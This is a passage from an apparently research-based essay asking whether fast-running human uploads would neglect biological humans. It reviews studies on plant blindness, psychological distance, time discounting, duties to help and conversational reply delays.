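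These results support the pessimist less than they seem to, because all three experiments used still pictures. People paid more attention to the animals and remembered them better even though nothing in the pictures moved, so the plants' slowness cannot have directly caused the difference. It may have done so indirectly, if people have learned over the years that animals do interesting things and plants don't. Another explanation is that plants grow close together and lack clear edges, so at a glance they merge into a green background. A third is that our ancestors may have had more urgent reasons to spot animals than plants. The last two explanations would not apply to an upload looking at a human, who has a face and a familiar outline at any speed.

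The essay *Ignored in sight, out of mind* describes research on "animacy", meaning how far people think of something as alive and able to move with a purpose. Plants generally rank lowest of all living things. In one study they ranked below viruses, whose movement is invisible to the naked eye. Cars and running water move visibly, but they are not clearly animate. Visible speed therefore explains only part of how alive something seems.

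Culture also affects how people see plants. Environmental History Now cites a study in which Indigenous Ngöbe adults in Panama were more likely than college students in the United States to think that plants act with intentions. Plants are equally slow in both countries, but the Ngöbe have different beliefs about what plants are and do, and those beliefs evidently influence whether people attribute intentions to plants despite their slowness. An upload would start with very detailed beliefs about what biological humans are and do.

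Weeds are an exception to plant blindness. According to *Ignored in sight, out of mind*, people notice plants as active things when they spread where nobody wants them, but people respond by pulling them up. Uploads might likewise notice humans mainly when humans obstructed them, for instance by refusing planning permission for a data centre, so attention alone would not amount to concern.

### Slow things that people value, and quick things they don't

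Overlooking something is different from thinking it doesn't matter. *Do People Value Plants Over Non-Living Entities?* (Pizza and Thomas, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the moral question. In it, 153 adults watched a video in which one person looked after a plant but knocked down a bucket, and another did the reverse. Most of the adults disliked and distrusted the person who harmed the plant, and they judged harming the plant more severely than harming the bucket. In a pilot, 17 young children thought the two acts about equally wrong. About 65% of them preferred the person who had looked after the plant, but with so few children, chance alone would produce a majority that large about one time in six.

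Neither the plant nor the bucket moved on its own, so adults give at least some weight to a living thing that looks completely still. But a bucket is a very low standard for comparison. People who would rather see a bucket knocked over than a plant may still let a builder clear a meadow, and participants in the experiment didn't have to give anything up for the plant.

People care a great deal about some slow living things. In 2023, two men felled the tree at Sycamore Gap, on Hadrian's Wall in northern England. The public was outraged, and a court later jailed each man for more than four years. Giant sequoias can live for 3,000 years, and people travel from other continents to see them. Slowness seems to be part of the appeal of very old trees. People also tend to be fond of tortoises and sloths. These are only examples, and no experiment seems to have compared people's concern for slow and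 quick animals that are otherwise alike. Still, they show that slowness doesn't rule out affection, even for living things that have much less in common with us than we would have with an upload.

The history of giant tortoises suggests that being too slow to object in time could endanger biological humans more than looking inert. Hungry whalers and pirates carried off tens of thousands of tortoises from the Galápagos because the animals were too slow to escape and could survive for months in a ship's hold without food or water. The sailors didn't need to believe that tortoises had no feelings to do this.

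Moving at our speed offers animals little protection. Critch's examples include insects and wildlife, many of which move as fast as we do or faster. People also kill tens of billions of chickens a year, although chickens walk at an ordinary pace. If we neglect fast creatures as readily as slow ones, our neglect of plants is weak evidence about the effect of speed.

A simpler explanation is that people neglect plants because they think plants feel nothing. This fits Gray and colleagues' finding that people are most reluctant to harm things they think can feel. If so, biological humans would be in a much better position than plants, because an upload knows that humans feel pain and remembers feeling it.

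Slowness may partly explain why people think plants feel nothing, and a defender of the plant argument could argue that it is the reason. Environmental History Now suggests something like this, drawing on timescale bias. But people have other grounds for doubting that plants feel, above all that plants have no nerves, and learning that a plant was slow for its kind would hardly change anyone's opinion of its feelings. Uploads would also know that humans have minds before seeing them slow down, whereas we see that plants are slow and have to guess whether they have minds.

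Believing that something can suffer does not guarantee decent treatment. Most people accept that chickens feel pain and eat them anyway, because they like the taste and other people do the killing. Uploads could still neglect humans, but the causes would be self-interest and habit, which could lead an upload running at ordinary human speed to do the same.

### A pea plant at human speed

If slowness hides minds from us, speeding up the picture should make them easier to see. Time-lapse films of plants are the obvious test. In these films, creeping stems seem to search for light, and tendrils seem to feel for something to hold. Environmental History Now quotes the writer Michael Pollan, who thought the plants in one such film looked like conscious individuals with intentions.

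Guerra and colleagues looked for this effect in the observer's motor system, the parts of the brain and spinal cord that control movement. Watching someone act tends to prime the muscles the observer would use for the same action, without making them move. Earlier experiments had found this response to animals, including a rat and an elephant grasping things, but not to moving objects or flowing water. The researchers wanted to know whether a plant would produce it too.

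Researchers photographed a pea plant every three minutes as its tendrils circled towards a wooden pole and closed around it. The 119 photographs covered just under six hours (21,420 seconds) and were played back in 4.5 seconds, about 4,760 times faster than real time. Thirty-two Italian adults aged 19 to 29 watched three films of the pea and three of a human hand. In each set, one film showed it keeping still, one showed it turning on its axis, and one showed it reaching for the pole and grasping it. A seventh film showed a hand circling towards the pole, as the pea does.

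During each film, a magnetic coil on the scalp delivered one pulse to the part of the brain that controls the right hand. The pulse made a muscle at the base of the index finger twitch, and a bigger twitch meant the motor system was more excitable at that moment. Each person saw every film 15 times. For comparison, the researchers measured twitches while people looked at a plain white cross.

Twitches were bigger than in this baseline condition when people watched the pea turning (p = 0.036) or grasping (p = 0.045), but not reliably bigger when the pea was still (p = 0.15). The turning hand also produced bigger twitches, but a hand grasping the pole normally did not, even though people see that movement every day. When the hand imitated the pea's circling approach, the twitches were bigger than for a normal grasp and not significantly different from those for the pea. Guerra and colleagues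 suggest that unfamiliar movements take more effort to interpret, and that people told to keep still suppress the urge to copy a familiar one.

The experiment is weak evidence that a plant's movement can engage an observer's motor system once it is fast enough to see. The researchers compared six films with the baseline, and none of the differences would be significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. When they compared the films with one another, the moving pea did not differ significantly from the still one.

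The researchers also did not measure moral concern or ask whether the pea seemed to have a mind. After the films, people filled in a ten-item questionnaire about the importance of plants, mostly covering facts and usefulness, such as whether plants produce oxygen and whether cities should have more of them. People with higher scores had smaller twitches. Guerra and colleagues think this may be because these people were more familiar with plants or felt more empathy with them. But the same pattern appeared when people watched a moving hand or a motionless plant, so it may reflect some general difference between the people and have little to do with how they saw the pea's movements.

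### Watching humans the same way

A fast upload could study humans as Guerra and colleagues studied the pea, by speeding up film of them. If it recorded people with an ordinary camera and played the film back at k times the original speed, they would walk, laugh and hesitate at the pace the upload remembers. This should work better than it does with plants, because speeding up the film restores movements and expressions that the upload learned to read when it had a body. In time-lapse, a pea looks a little like a reaching hand, but the viewer has to guess whether the likeness means anything.

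An upload would have plenty of film of humans to watch, but it would have to wait for the film to be recorded. At k = 1,000, an hour of someone's life takes 42 subjective days to record and one subjective hour to watch. The upload lives through a thousand subjective days in each calendar day. If it did nothing else and never slept, it could watch everything that a thousand people did that day, each at normal speed. No human could pay that much attention to that many people. An upload that wanted to understand the lives of biological humans would have plenty of time to do so without slowing down.

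Watching a film is one-sided, however, because the upload would see what people had already done and they would not see the upload. It could also edit the film, skipping the dull parts or keeping only the scenes that suited its opinion of humans. Environmental History Now raises a related worry that time-lapse imposes our timescale on plants when we might try to meet them on theirs. This matters less for humans on film, since the sped-up version shows their lives at the pace they experience them.

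The bigger limitation is that uploads would have to want to watch. People have been making time-lapse films of plants for more than a century, and most of us have seen and enjoyed some. Yet endangered plants in the United States still received less than 4% of the money spent on endangered species.

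## Psychological distance, abstract thinking and discounting of the future

An upload running at a thousand times human speed would wait a thousand subjective years for an event one calendar year away. Construal level theory, the best-known psychological account of how such distance affects thinking, holds that people think about distant things more abstractly. It doesn't predict that people neglect distant things, and large recent tests have found little sign of the shift towards abstract thinking it depends on. Ordinary impatience could do more to weaken an upload's concern for humans. An upload that discounted the future by only 1% per subjective year would give almost no weight to a harm one calendar year away, though it is doubtful that people discount others' welfare that steeply or consistently.

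### From distance to abstraction to judgment

The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope published an early version of construal level theory in 1998. The theory concerns psychological distance, which is how far something seems from oneself and from the here and now. An event can be distant in time or space, a person can be socially distant because they are unlike oneself, and an outcome can be distant because it is unlikely. According to the theory, distance leads people to think more abstractly, which changes their judgments and choices.

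*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first step with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but by the day before, the guest is thinking about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

Psychologists usually measure abstraction with a questionnaire called the Behavior Identification Form. It lists everyday actions and offers two descriptions of each, one about how people do it and one about why. Locking a door, for example, is either "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The more often someone picks the "why" description, the more abstractly they are thinking.

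The second step, from abstraction to moral judgment, assumes that moral rules are general and that excuses depend on the details of a case. *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences* gives the example of someone who cleans the house with an old Israeli flag. People who imagined this happening in the distant future tended to describe it as desecrating a national symbol rather than as cutting a flag into rags. If distance hides the details, it should make wrongs look worse and good deeds look better.

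This would have mixed results for biological humans. An upload weighing a plan that would harm them next year would probably see the plan as wrong, without considering circumstances that might seem to excuse it. *Near-Far Summary*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, similarly concludes that people are more idealistic about distant things than near ones. But such an upload would also make few allowances for humans who behaved badly.

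### The distances that a speed gap would create

The faster an upload runs, the further away future events are in subjective time. At k = 1,000, something that will happen to a human in a decade is 10,000 subjective years away, almost as long as the time since the last ice age ended. Past events become more distant in the same way. But a harm happening now is not distant in time, however slowly the victim moves. If temporal distance alone made uploads neglect people, it would affect their planning and their memory of old injuries more than their response to someone in pain in front of them.

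Most experiments on distance in time compare tomorrow with next year. For an upload at k = 1,000, a subjective day passes in 86 calendar seconds and a subjective year in under nine hours. Even if the experiments were beyond dispute, we could use them only to infer how an upload thinks about a human's next minute or two compared with the rest of that human's day, and we would have to extrapolate to anything later.

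A speed gap would also create social distance, because minds that live at such different rates have less in common. It might also make future events seem less likely. People rightly distrust predictions about the year 3000, and an upload might distrust a forecast about next summer in the same way, even though a year of human affairs would be no harder to predict than it is now. The speed gap creates no physical distance, since an upload could run in the building where the human lives.

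*Near-Far Summary* quotes Trope and Liberman's view that thinking of an event as distant in one way leads people to think of it as distant in other ways. If that is right, an upload used to thinking of human events as centuries away might come to see humans as more alien than they are.

### Whether distant wrongs look worse

*Judging near and distant virtue and vice* (Eyal, Liberman and Trope, 2008) found what the theory predicts. Participants read about acts that offend most people but had mitigating details, such as a brother and sister who have sex once, using contraception, or a family that eats its dead dog. They judged these acts more severely when they imagined them happening next year instead of tomorrow, or when they took another person's viewpoint instead of their own. They also thought better of good deeds, such as adopting a disabled child, when these were further in the future.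 The studies were small, with 58 participants in the one on future wrongs and 40 in the one on social distance.

In *Construal levels and moral judgment*, Gong and Medin (2012) tried to extend the finding by making people think abstractly without mentioning distance. They asked 34 students at Northwestern University to think about improving their health. Half explained why they would do it, then why that reason mattered, and so on, giving increasingly abstract reasons. The other half explained how they would do it, giving increasingly concrete answers. Everyone then rated four wrongs on a scale whose top score, 5, meant extremely unacceptable. The abstract thinkers judged the wrongs more leniently, averaging 2.55 compared with 3.67 for the concrete thinkers.

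Two more experiments gave similar results. Students who had thought abstractly were slightly more forgiving of someone who abandoned a friend in danger of alcohol poisoning, and less impressed by good deeds (4.03 out of 6, compared with 4.75). Gong and Medin then repeated the original experiment on distance in time and again found the opposite of what Eyal and colleagues had reported.

Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, repeated the experiments in Belgrade with the original materials and larger samples. They found that 116 students judged a wrong no differently whether they imagined it happening tomorrow or next year. They also found no difference when they pooled the data from Israel, the United States and Serbia, 210 people in all. A separate experiment on good deeds found no reliable effect of time either.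 Like Gong and Medin, they found that abstract thinking made people more lenient.

Social distance was the exception. The students judged wrongs more harshly from someone else's viewpoint than from their own (3.91 compared with 3.47 out of 5), as Eyal and colleagues had found. But the researchers had asked them to take the viewpoint of a particular person they knew, so the students may have thought that their acquaintances were easier to shock. The experiment also differs greatly from the case of uploads and humans, because it did not compare wrongs done to people like oneself with wrongs done to people unlike oneself.

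Eyal, Liberman and Trope, who support the theory, offered an explanation for the reversal in *Thinking of Why a Transgression Occurred May Draw Attention to Extenuating Circumstances* (2014). They suggested that when people ask why siblings slept together, they think of mitigating details, such as "because they loved each other", rather than principles. In a new study of 83 students, those who considered why someone had done wrong reported thinking less about the moral rule and more about the circumstances. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to apply. If asking "why" makes people think more abstractly about locking doors and less abstractly about incest, we can't predict whether it would make an upload think more or less abstractly about humans.

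Distance may change what people pay attention to without making them harsher. In an experiment from *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, people far from a character called Alex judged him no more harshly overall than people near him did. But the far group's judgments depended more on whether Alex had a longer-range intention, as opposed to an intention about the immediate act. The far group rated his responsibility at 5.70 on average when he had the longer-range intention and 3.87 when he didn't, compared with 5.02 and 4.19 in the near group. An upload that judged humans by their long-range plans might be fairer to someone who blurts out an insult than an upload that analysed each slow word.

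The best evidence that distance reduces moral condemnation comes from outside this line of research. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, interviewed 237 adults, from villagers in the Amazon, Fiji and Ukraine to city dwellers in California. The interviewers described seven serious wrongs, including theft, wife-beating, rape and bribing a witness, and asked how bad each one was, then how bad it would be if it had happened long ago or far away in another society. In all seven societies, people judged the distant wrongs less bad, the opposite of what construal level theory predicts.

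Fessler and colleagues expected this on evolutionary grounds. Condemning someone takes effort and can make enemies, and its benefits come mostly from deterring people nearby or improving one's reputation with them. An upload's reputation would depend largely on other uploads, who could respond to its conduct thousands of times faster than humans could. If the evolutionary account is right, an upload's inherited outrage would be strongest when uploads wronged each other.

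The study's questions tested more than distance, though, because "another society" and "long ago" suggest different customs too. People also rated each act several times in a row with only the circumstances changed, which may have encouraged them to give a different answer each time.

If uploads did share this tendency, it would matter most for old injuries. At k = 1,000, if a human complained about something an upload did last month, the upload would have done it 82 years ago in its own time. In England, people generally have six years to sue over a broken contract. If courts counted those years in the upload's time, the deadline would pass in a little over two calendar days.

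### A test with 11,775 people

All the predictions drawn from construal level theory depend on its first claim, that distance makes people think abstractly. Calderon and colleagues tested that claim in 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. They repeated two influential experiments, one on distance in time and one on distance in space, as closely as they could. They found no suitable experiments to repeat for social distance and likelihood, so they adapted the designs of the first two. They randomly assigned each of the 11,775 participants to one of the four experiments, and each participant completed some or all of the Behavior Identification Form.

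The table gives effects in standard deviations (d), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. A positive number means people described distant actions more abstractly, as the theory predicts.

| Kind of distance | What people imagined | Original effect | New effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing things tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | Moving to a flat near their own city or near a remote one | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
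| Social | A person like them or unlike them doing things | No original study | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who was 95% or 5% likely to move house | No original study | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

Only time had an effect in the predicted direction, and the effect was less than a tenth of its original size. People who imagined next year chose the abstract description for an average of 9.41 of the 19 actions, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. That difference came from only five of the actions, and another five showed a clear effect in the opposite direction. The original experiment on time had 32 participants, and the typical earlier study of this kind had 70. Calderon and colleagues calculate that a researcher would need 4,927 to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as theirs.

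In an earlier check, the researchers directly told people to think abstractly or concretely, and the questionnaire registered a very large difference (1.42). A weak questionnaire therefore doesn't explain the result.

The result for social distance was clearly the opposite of what was predicted. The questionnaire's abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer than its concrete ones. "Securing the house", for example, sounds more responsible than "putting a key in the lock". Participants apparently gave the nicer descriptions to the person who resembled them. In one version, a 24-year-old British woman would read about either Hannah, who was 26 and shared her interests, or Paul, who was 44 and had little in common with her. Once the researchers allowed for how pleasant each description sounded, the effect of social distance disappeared (0.006).

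The people in this experiment did not think more abstractly about someone unlike them, but they did describe that person's actions less favourably. Similarly, Hernandez and colleagues found that observers mildly dislike people who walk unusually slowly. These findings suggest that uploads could feel somewhat less goodwill towards biological humans who are very unlike them, whether or not they also think about those humans more abstractly.

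Another large check went just as badly for the theory. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, describes a project that repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies, each with 2.5 times as many participants as the original, for a total of 6,513 people. Nineteen failed to replicate. Because the sample was random, critics can't easily say that the researchers chose the weakest studies.

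### The defence of the theory

Two published replies dispute what the multi-laboratory test shows. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* argues that many participants were inattentive, that some were not native speakers of the language they read, and that some translations changed the meaning of the materials. It also argues that the methods of creating distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with how pleasant things sounded, and that the checks did not test the methods actually used. It reports a reanalysis of some of the data and a new study, both of which show an effect of distance in time.

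Some of these objections have substance. About 17% of participants could not correctly say afterwards what they had been asked to imagine. To check that the instructions worked, Calderon and colleagues had people rate the distances in an experiment other than their own. They rated "next year" only about one standard deviation further off than "tomorrow", which is less than I would expect from people who were paying close attention.

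But leaving out the people who had misunderstood barely changed the results. The estimate for time stayed at 0.08, although it was no longer quite distinguishable from zero. Bad translations should have produced different results in different languages, but the researchers found no sign that language or country mattered. The objection about pleasantness applies mainly to social distance, where correcting for it gave no effect in the theory's favour. The same correction raised the estimate for time slightly, to 0.12.

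An earlier study gives the defenders better support. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, did more to make people imagine the future. They had students pick the correct date for one day or one year ahead, then spend a minute imagining their lives at that time. They also published their analysis plan in advance. Among the 485 students left after exclusions, those thinking a year ahead chose an average of 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.60 for those thinking a day ahead, an effect size of 0.28 with an uncertainty range of 0.10 to 0.46. But they also list an unpublished study of 897 people that found a small effect in the opposite direction.

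Distance in time probably makes people think a little more abstractly, at least when they imagine it. The effect is too small to explain a large change in how uploads regard humans, unless it keeps growing over a thousand years, and nobody has tested anything like that. The evidence for a link from abstract thinking to moral judgment is weaker, because the experiments that tested it directly found the opposite of what the theory predicted.

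The other reply, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, recommends revising the theory as evidence accumulates rather than treating the results as a simple success or failure. That may be good advice for psychologists, but a forecast about uploads needs a more reliable basis, because nobody knows which special conditions would apply to a mind that has never existed.

### Impatience on a subjective clock

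People can care less about the future without thinking about it abstractly. Economists use the term "time preference" for giving a benefit or harm less weight simply because it comes later. In the standard model, the weight shrinks by the same proportion every year. For an upload that counts in its own years, the formula is:

weight = 1 / (1 + r)^(k × t)

Here r is the discount rate per subjective year and t is the delay in calendar years. With r at 1%, k at 1,000 and a delay of one year, the weight is 1/1.01^1000, or about 1/21,000. To this upload, preventing one death today would matter about as much as preventing 21,000 deaths a year from now. A biological human with the same 1% rate would give a death next year 99% of the weight of a death today.

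The upload's concern for future harms would halve every 70 subjective years, which is not unusually impatient, but those 70 years would pass in 25 calendar days. To give harms a calendar year away as much weight as the biological human does, the upload would have to discount at about a thousandth of 1% per subjective year.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate and the shape of the discount curve. When people in experiments choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later, their discount rate usually falls as the delay grows. Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of this pattern, replaces the formula above with 1 / (1 + r × k × t). The table shows how much of its full weight a harm would keep for an upload at k = 1,000.

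| Discounting rule | One calendar day away | 30 days away | One year away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per subjective year | 99.7% | 92% | 37% |
| 1% per subjective year | 97% | 44% | 1/21,000 |
| 3% per subjective year | 92% | 9% | About 1 in 7 trillion |
| Hyperbolic, with r at 1% | 97% | 55% | 9% |

At a 1% discount rate, next year's harm counts almost two thousand times more under the hyperbolic rule than under the standard one. The figure of 1/21,000 therefore depends on the choice of model, and nobody has observed how people weigh events a thousand years ahead in their own lives.

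The first column also shows that even a steep discounter would take a harm seriously once it was close. An upload that ignored a flood expected the following year would care about it almost fully the day before, when the upload would still have 2.7 subjective years to think. The delay would do no damage if thinking alone could prevent the flood, but concrete takes days to set and crops take months to grow. Humans would be most at risk from harms that take slow physical work to prevent, because that work would have to begin while the harm still seemed centuries away to the upload.

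An upload could discount money without discounting welfare. In Hanson's scenario the economy doubles about every month, so an investment would grow roughly 4,000-fold in a year. An upload that wanted a million pounds for flood defences next year could set aside about £250 today. The small sum would reflect the expected return, even if it looked like indifference to the flood. At k = 1,000, a doubling every month is growth of about 0.8% per subjective year, which suggests that an interest rate near 1% would be normal in that economy. If uploads routinely applied that rate to lives as well as money, they would reach the neglect in the table without anyone deciding that humans didn't matter.

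### Whether people discount other people's futures

People are impatient for their own rewards because waiting is unpleasant. It is less clear why that impatience should make someone else's future broken leg matter less, but people sometimes seem to think this way. In 1994 the economists Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney reported surveys of 3,000 households about programmes to save lives. The median respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving six people in 25 years, or 45 people in a hundred years. An upload at k = 1,000 lives through a hundred subjective years in about five weeks. If it discounted lives at the same rate per subjective year, it would choose to save one person now over 44 people five weeks from now.

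The implied discount rate is about 7% a year over 25 years and about 4% a year over 100 years. It falls as the delay grows, as people's discount rates for money tend to. Some respondents may also have been optimistic that people in the future would find other ways to save those lives, rather than indifferent to them.

The psychologist Shane Frederick cast doubt on the finding in 2003 by showing that the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. When he asked people directly to compare a death next year with a death a century from now, most called them equally bad, even though people seem to discount future lives when choosing between programmes.

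Institutions can also refuse to discount the future. The American government's radiation limits for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada covered the next million years. The store never opened, so the rule required little sacrifice, but officials thought they owed something to people a thousand generations away.

Evidence about concern for future generations probably underestimates how much an upload would care about biological humans, because those humans already exist. Nobody alive today will be alive in a thousand years, so our concern for people living then isn't for anyone we know. But an upload may remember having dinner with a woman who will drown in a flood next year. The nearest human equivalent may be a parent thinking about a small child's old age. Seventy years is far off, but most parents would be horrified to hear that their child's pain at 75 counts for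 half as much as it would today.

Discounting by one's own clock also has consequences that most people would find absurd. For an upload that stayed running, next year's flood would be a thousand subjective years away and would count for 1/21,000 of its full weight. If the upload planned to switch itself off tonight for a year, the same flood would be only a few hours away on its own clock and would count almost in full, even though nothing about the victims would have changed. Two copies of the same person running at different speeds would disagree, by a factor of thousands, about how much a stranger's death mattered.

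An upload with time to reflect would very likely notice this. It might decide to discount other people's futures by calendar time, or not at all. It might still discount for uncertainty, which is reasonable because a predicted harm may never happen. But most of the uncertainty about a human's coming year comes from weather, illness and other people, and doesn't depend on how fast uploads run. Only the uncertainty that uploads themselves create, such as whether they will have transformed the economy by then, grows with their speed.

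### Distance and the duty to help

A fast upload could often help a biological human who was in trouble now, and time preference would not justify refusing. Philosophers have long debated whether distance weakens the duty to help. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if we ought to wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, we have as much reason to save a starving child on another continent. Many people feel that the nearby child has the stronger claim.

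The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann asked in 2013 whether distance itself affects how strongly people feel that someone ought to help. People nearby usually differ from people far away in other ways too. We see their trouble directly instead of hearing about it, we tend to belong to the same group, and we can usually do more for them. In five experiments that separated distance from these other differences, distance alone had no effect on the feeling.

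The study tested distance in space, so its result is not direct evidence about speed. But it suggests looking at what would accompany a difference in speed, including differences in group membership and in how directly an upload sees trouble. Group membership is a large subject of its own. An upload with a camera would have a clear view of an emergency and plenty of time to understand it. Someone who stops breathing has about four minutes before brain damage begins, which is nearly three subjective days at k = 1,000. Before the victim's lips turned blue, an upload could read the medical literature, find the nearest person with training and work out what to tell them.

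An upload's ability to act would be much more limited. An ambulance that takes eight minutes to arrive would take more than five subjective days, and no amount of thinking would make it arrive sooner. Helping could also require a sacrifice with no close human parallel. Singer's argument relies on the rescuer giving up very little, perhaps a pair of shoes and a few minutes. An upload that stayed with someone through an hour-long crisis would spend six subjective weeks doing so, unless it could pause or hand over to something slower. We honor humans who do that much for a stranger. An upload that declined might be weighing the sacrifice as we would, without discounting the human's life at all.

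People who believe that distance is irrelevant may not act on that belief. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* reports a study in which 240 people considered 24 dilemmas. Some judged whether an action was acceptable, and others said whether they would do it. Closeness to the potential victim influenced what people said they would do more than what they judged acceptable. The dilemmas were about whether to harm someone for others' benefit, and closeness meant a personal relationship, so the study is only weak evidence about uploads. Still, if helping works the same way, uploads could agree that a stranger living at human speed has as strong a claim as anyone, yet regularly help their friends first.

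## Slow replies, lost contact and the option of slowing down

Biological humans are more likely to be among the friends an upload helps first if the two can keep in touch. People feel less connected to someone whose replies come even a fraction of a second late, and an upload running at a thousand times human speed would wait what felt like minutes for the quickest reply. The upload could slow down or run a slow copy of itself, either of which would take very little computing. But a slow copy would quickly lose touch with the fast uploads who made the decisions.

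Contact matters because people care most about those they deal with. Friendships usually fade when friends stop talking, though family ties tend to last longer. People can also care without any contact, as when they grieve for the dead or send money to strangers. Losing contact would therefore threaten an upload's affection for particular humans more than its knowledge that they have minds or its willingness to respect their interests. But affection often leads people to notice that someone needs help before that person asks.

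### One exchange at k = 1,000

Suppose DigiDave, the upload from Chalmers's example, phones his mother and asks, "How did the appointment go?" At her speed the question takes two seconds, which is 33 minutes for him. She thinks for five seconds, or 83 of his minutes. Her twelve-word answer takes another 80 minutes. This exchange takes more than three hours of his time, and an hour's conversation would take 41.7 days.

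DigiDave could do something else while she spoke, then play her answer back at a comfortable speed, as with the sped-up recordings described earlier. The call would then be more like an exchange of letters. If she took four hours to answer an email, he would wait five and a half months, about as long as a letter from London took to reach Calcutta by sailing ship. Some marriages and friendships survived on letters like that. But Chicago Booth's *Conversation bubbles as puzzle pieces* argues that live talk connects people much better than email or texting, because quick responses show each person that the other is interested.

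DigiDave's mother would notice nothing wrong. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns in a conversation, which would give him more than three minutes of his own time to choose his words. He would never hesitate, interrupt or lose track of the conversation.

Live conversation would become difficult at speedups far below a thousandfold. At k = 10, the usual pause between speakers would last two subjective seconds and each word would last four. An upload that wanted to chat with a human would have to slow down almost to human speed.

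### What a late reply does

Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2022) recorded 322 ten-minute conversations among 66 people, most of whom had not met before, for *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation*. Afterwards each person watched the recording and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt at each moment. People felt more connected in conversations with shorter gaps between turns, and enjoyed them more. Within a conversation, they also felt slightly more connected when replies came faster. This pattern within conversations appeared again when 22 of the participants came back to talk with close friends.

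Between strangers, a partner's reply speed predicted how connected someone felt nearly three times as strongly as their own reply speed, which had no reliable effect. If that holds for uploads, DigiDave's mother would feel close to him after the call, but he would feel much less close to her because her replies would seem slow to him, so humans might go on trusting uploads that had stopped caring about them.

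Fast replies might simply be a result of getting on well. To check whether timing matters in itself, the researchers edited clips from six of the conversations, cutting the gaps to a fifth of their length or doubling them, and played the clips to 450 listeners. The listeners thought the speakers were more connected when the gaps were shorter. Doubling the gaps made the conversations seem less enjoyable, but the drop in how connected the speakers seemed was too small to be reliable. The listeners also took no part in the conversations they judged.

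A quick reply is a reasonable sign of attention between ordinary people. *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* found that people who showed more signs of good listening also replied faster. Reply speed would mean nothing between an upload and a human, because the human would be slow however hard they listened. The upload would know this but might still feel ignored.

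When people don't know why a reply is late, they may blame the person replying. Schoenenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Why are you so slow?*, added delays of up to 1.2 seconds to telephone calls. Callers didn't rate the quality of the line any lower, but they thought the person at the other end was less attentive, less extraverted and less conscientious. Similarly, *Slow Lies* reports that people think an answer is less sincere when it comes after a delay, and warns that this could count against innocent suspects.

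An upload could hardly make the callers' mistake, because no one would take a gap of more than three minutes for a lapse of attention. Schoenenberg and colleagues suggest that people who know each other's usual pace are more likely to recognise a delay as a technical problem. But recognising the cause would not make the conversation any easier. They describe a 1966 experiment in which pairs of people matched pictures over a delayed line. With a round-trip delay of 1.8 seconds, the speakers needed more words to do the same task.

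### Friends, strangers and other groups

Silence can even bring friends closer. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* (Templeton, Chang and colleagues, 2023) examined gaps of more than two seconds in 261 conversations between strangers and 65 between friends. Strangers felt less connected as a long gap began, and even less connected after it ended. Friends had more of these gaps and felt more connected going into them, especially the longer ones. Three research assistants who didn't know which pairs were friends watched a hundred clips, in which the friends were often laughing, and also found the friends' gaps less awkward.

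This gives some hope for DigiDave and his mother, who know each other very well. However, the friends went through their silences together, sitting across a table where each could see the other smile or think. When DigiDave's mother pauses for five seconds, he spends 83 minutes alone without her noticing.

Most biological humans would not know any uploads to begin with. In Hanson's scenario, nearly all uploads are copies of at most a few thousand people. If a thousand originals each had 200 friends and relatives, only one biological human in 40,000 would have known one of the originals.

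They might also seem to belong to a different group, which can change how people respond to a delay. In *The Fragility of Intergroup Relations*, Pearson, West and colleagues had 72 pairs of American students talk for six minutes over closed-circuit television about the Iraq war or the 2004 election. In some pairs, both students were from the white majority or both were from an ethnic minority. The other pairs were mixed. For about half the pairs, the researchers delayed the sound and picture by one second without the students noticing. The delay made students in mixed pairs more anxious and less interested in talking again. It didn't reduce interest in the other pairs, and if anything those students felt less anxious.

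The mixed pairs lost interest mainly because each student thought the other seemed anxious. Pearson and colleagues think people expect conversations with another group to go badly and take an ambiguous pause as proof that they are. The study had only 29 mixed pairs, and the effect on interest was barely statistically significant. An upload would also know why the reply was delayed. But the result suggests slowness would do more damage if uploads already thought of humans as a separate group.

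### Moving in time together

Dancing, marching and singing in time may also bring people together, and an upload at k = 1,000 could do none of these with a human. *Prosocial Consequences of Interpersonal Synchrony* (Rennung and Göritz, 2016) combined 60 experiments in which some participants moved or felt sensations in time with each other and others did not. The synchronized participants were warmer or more helpful to each other by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

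Experimenters may have caused part of that effect, since in most of the studies they knew which group each participant was in and could have encouraged the result they expected. In the nine experiments on behaviour that ruled this out, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Participants' own expectations may also have contributed. Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022), in *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research*, described a well-known experiment on walking in step to 216 people and asked them to predict how the walkers would feel afterwards. Their predictions, based only on the description, closely matched the original results.

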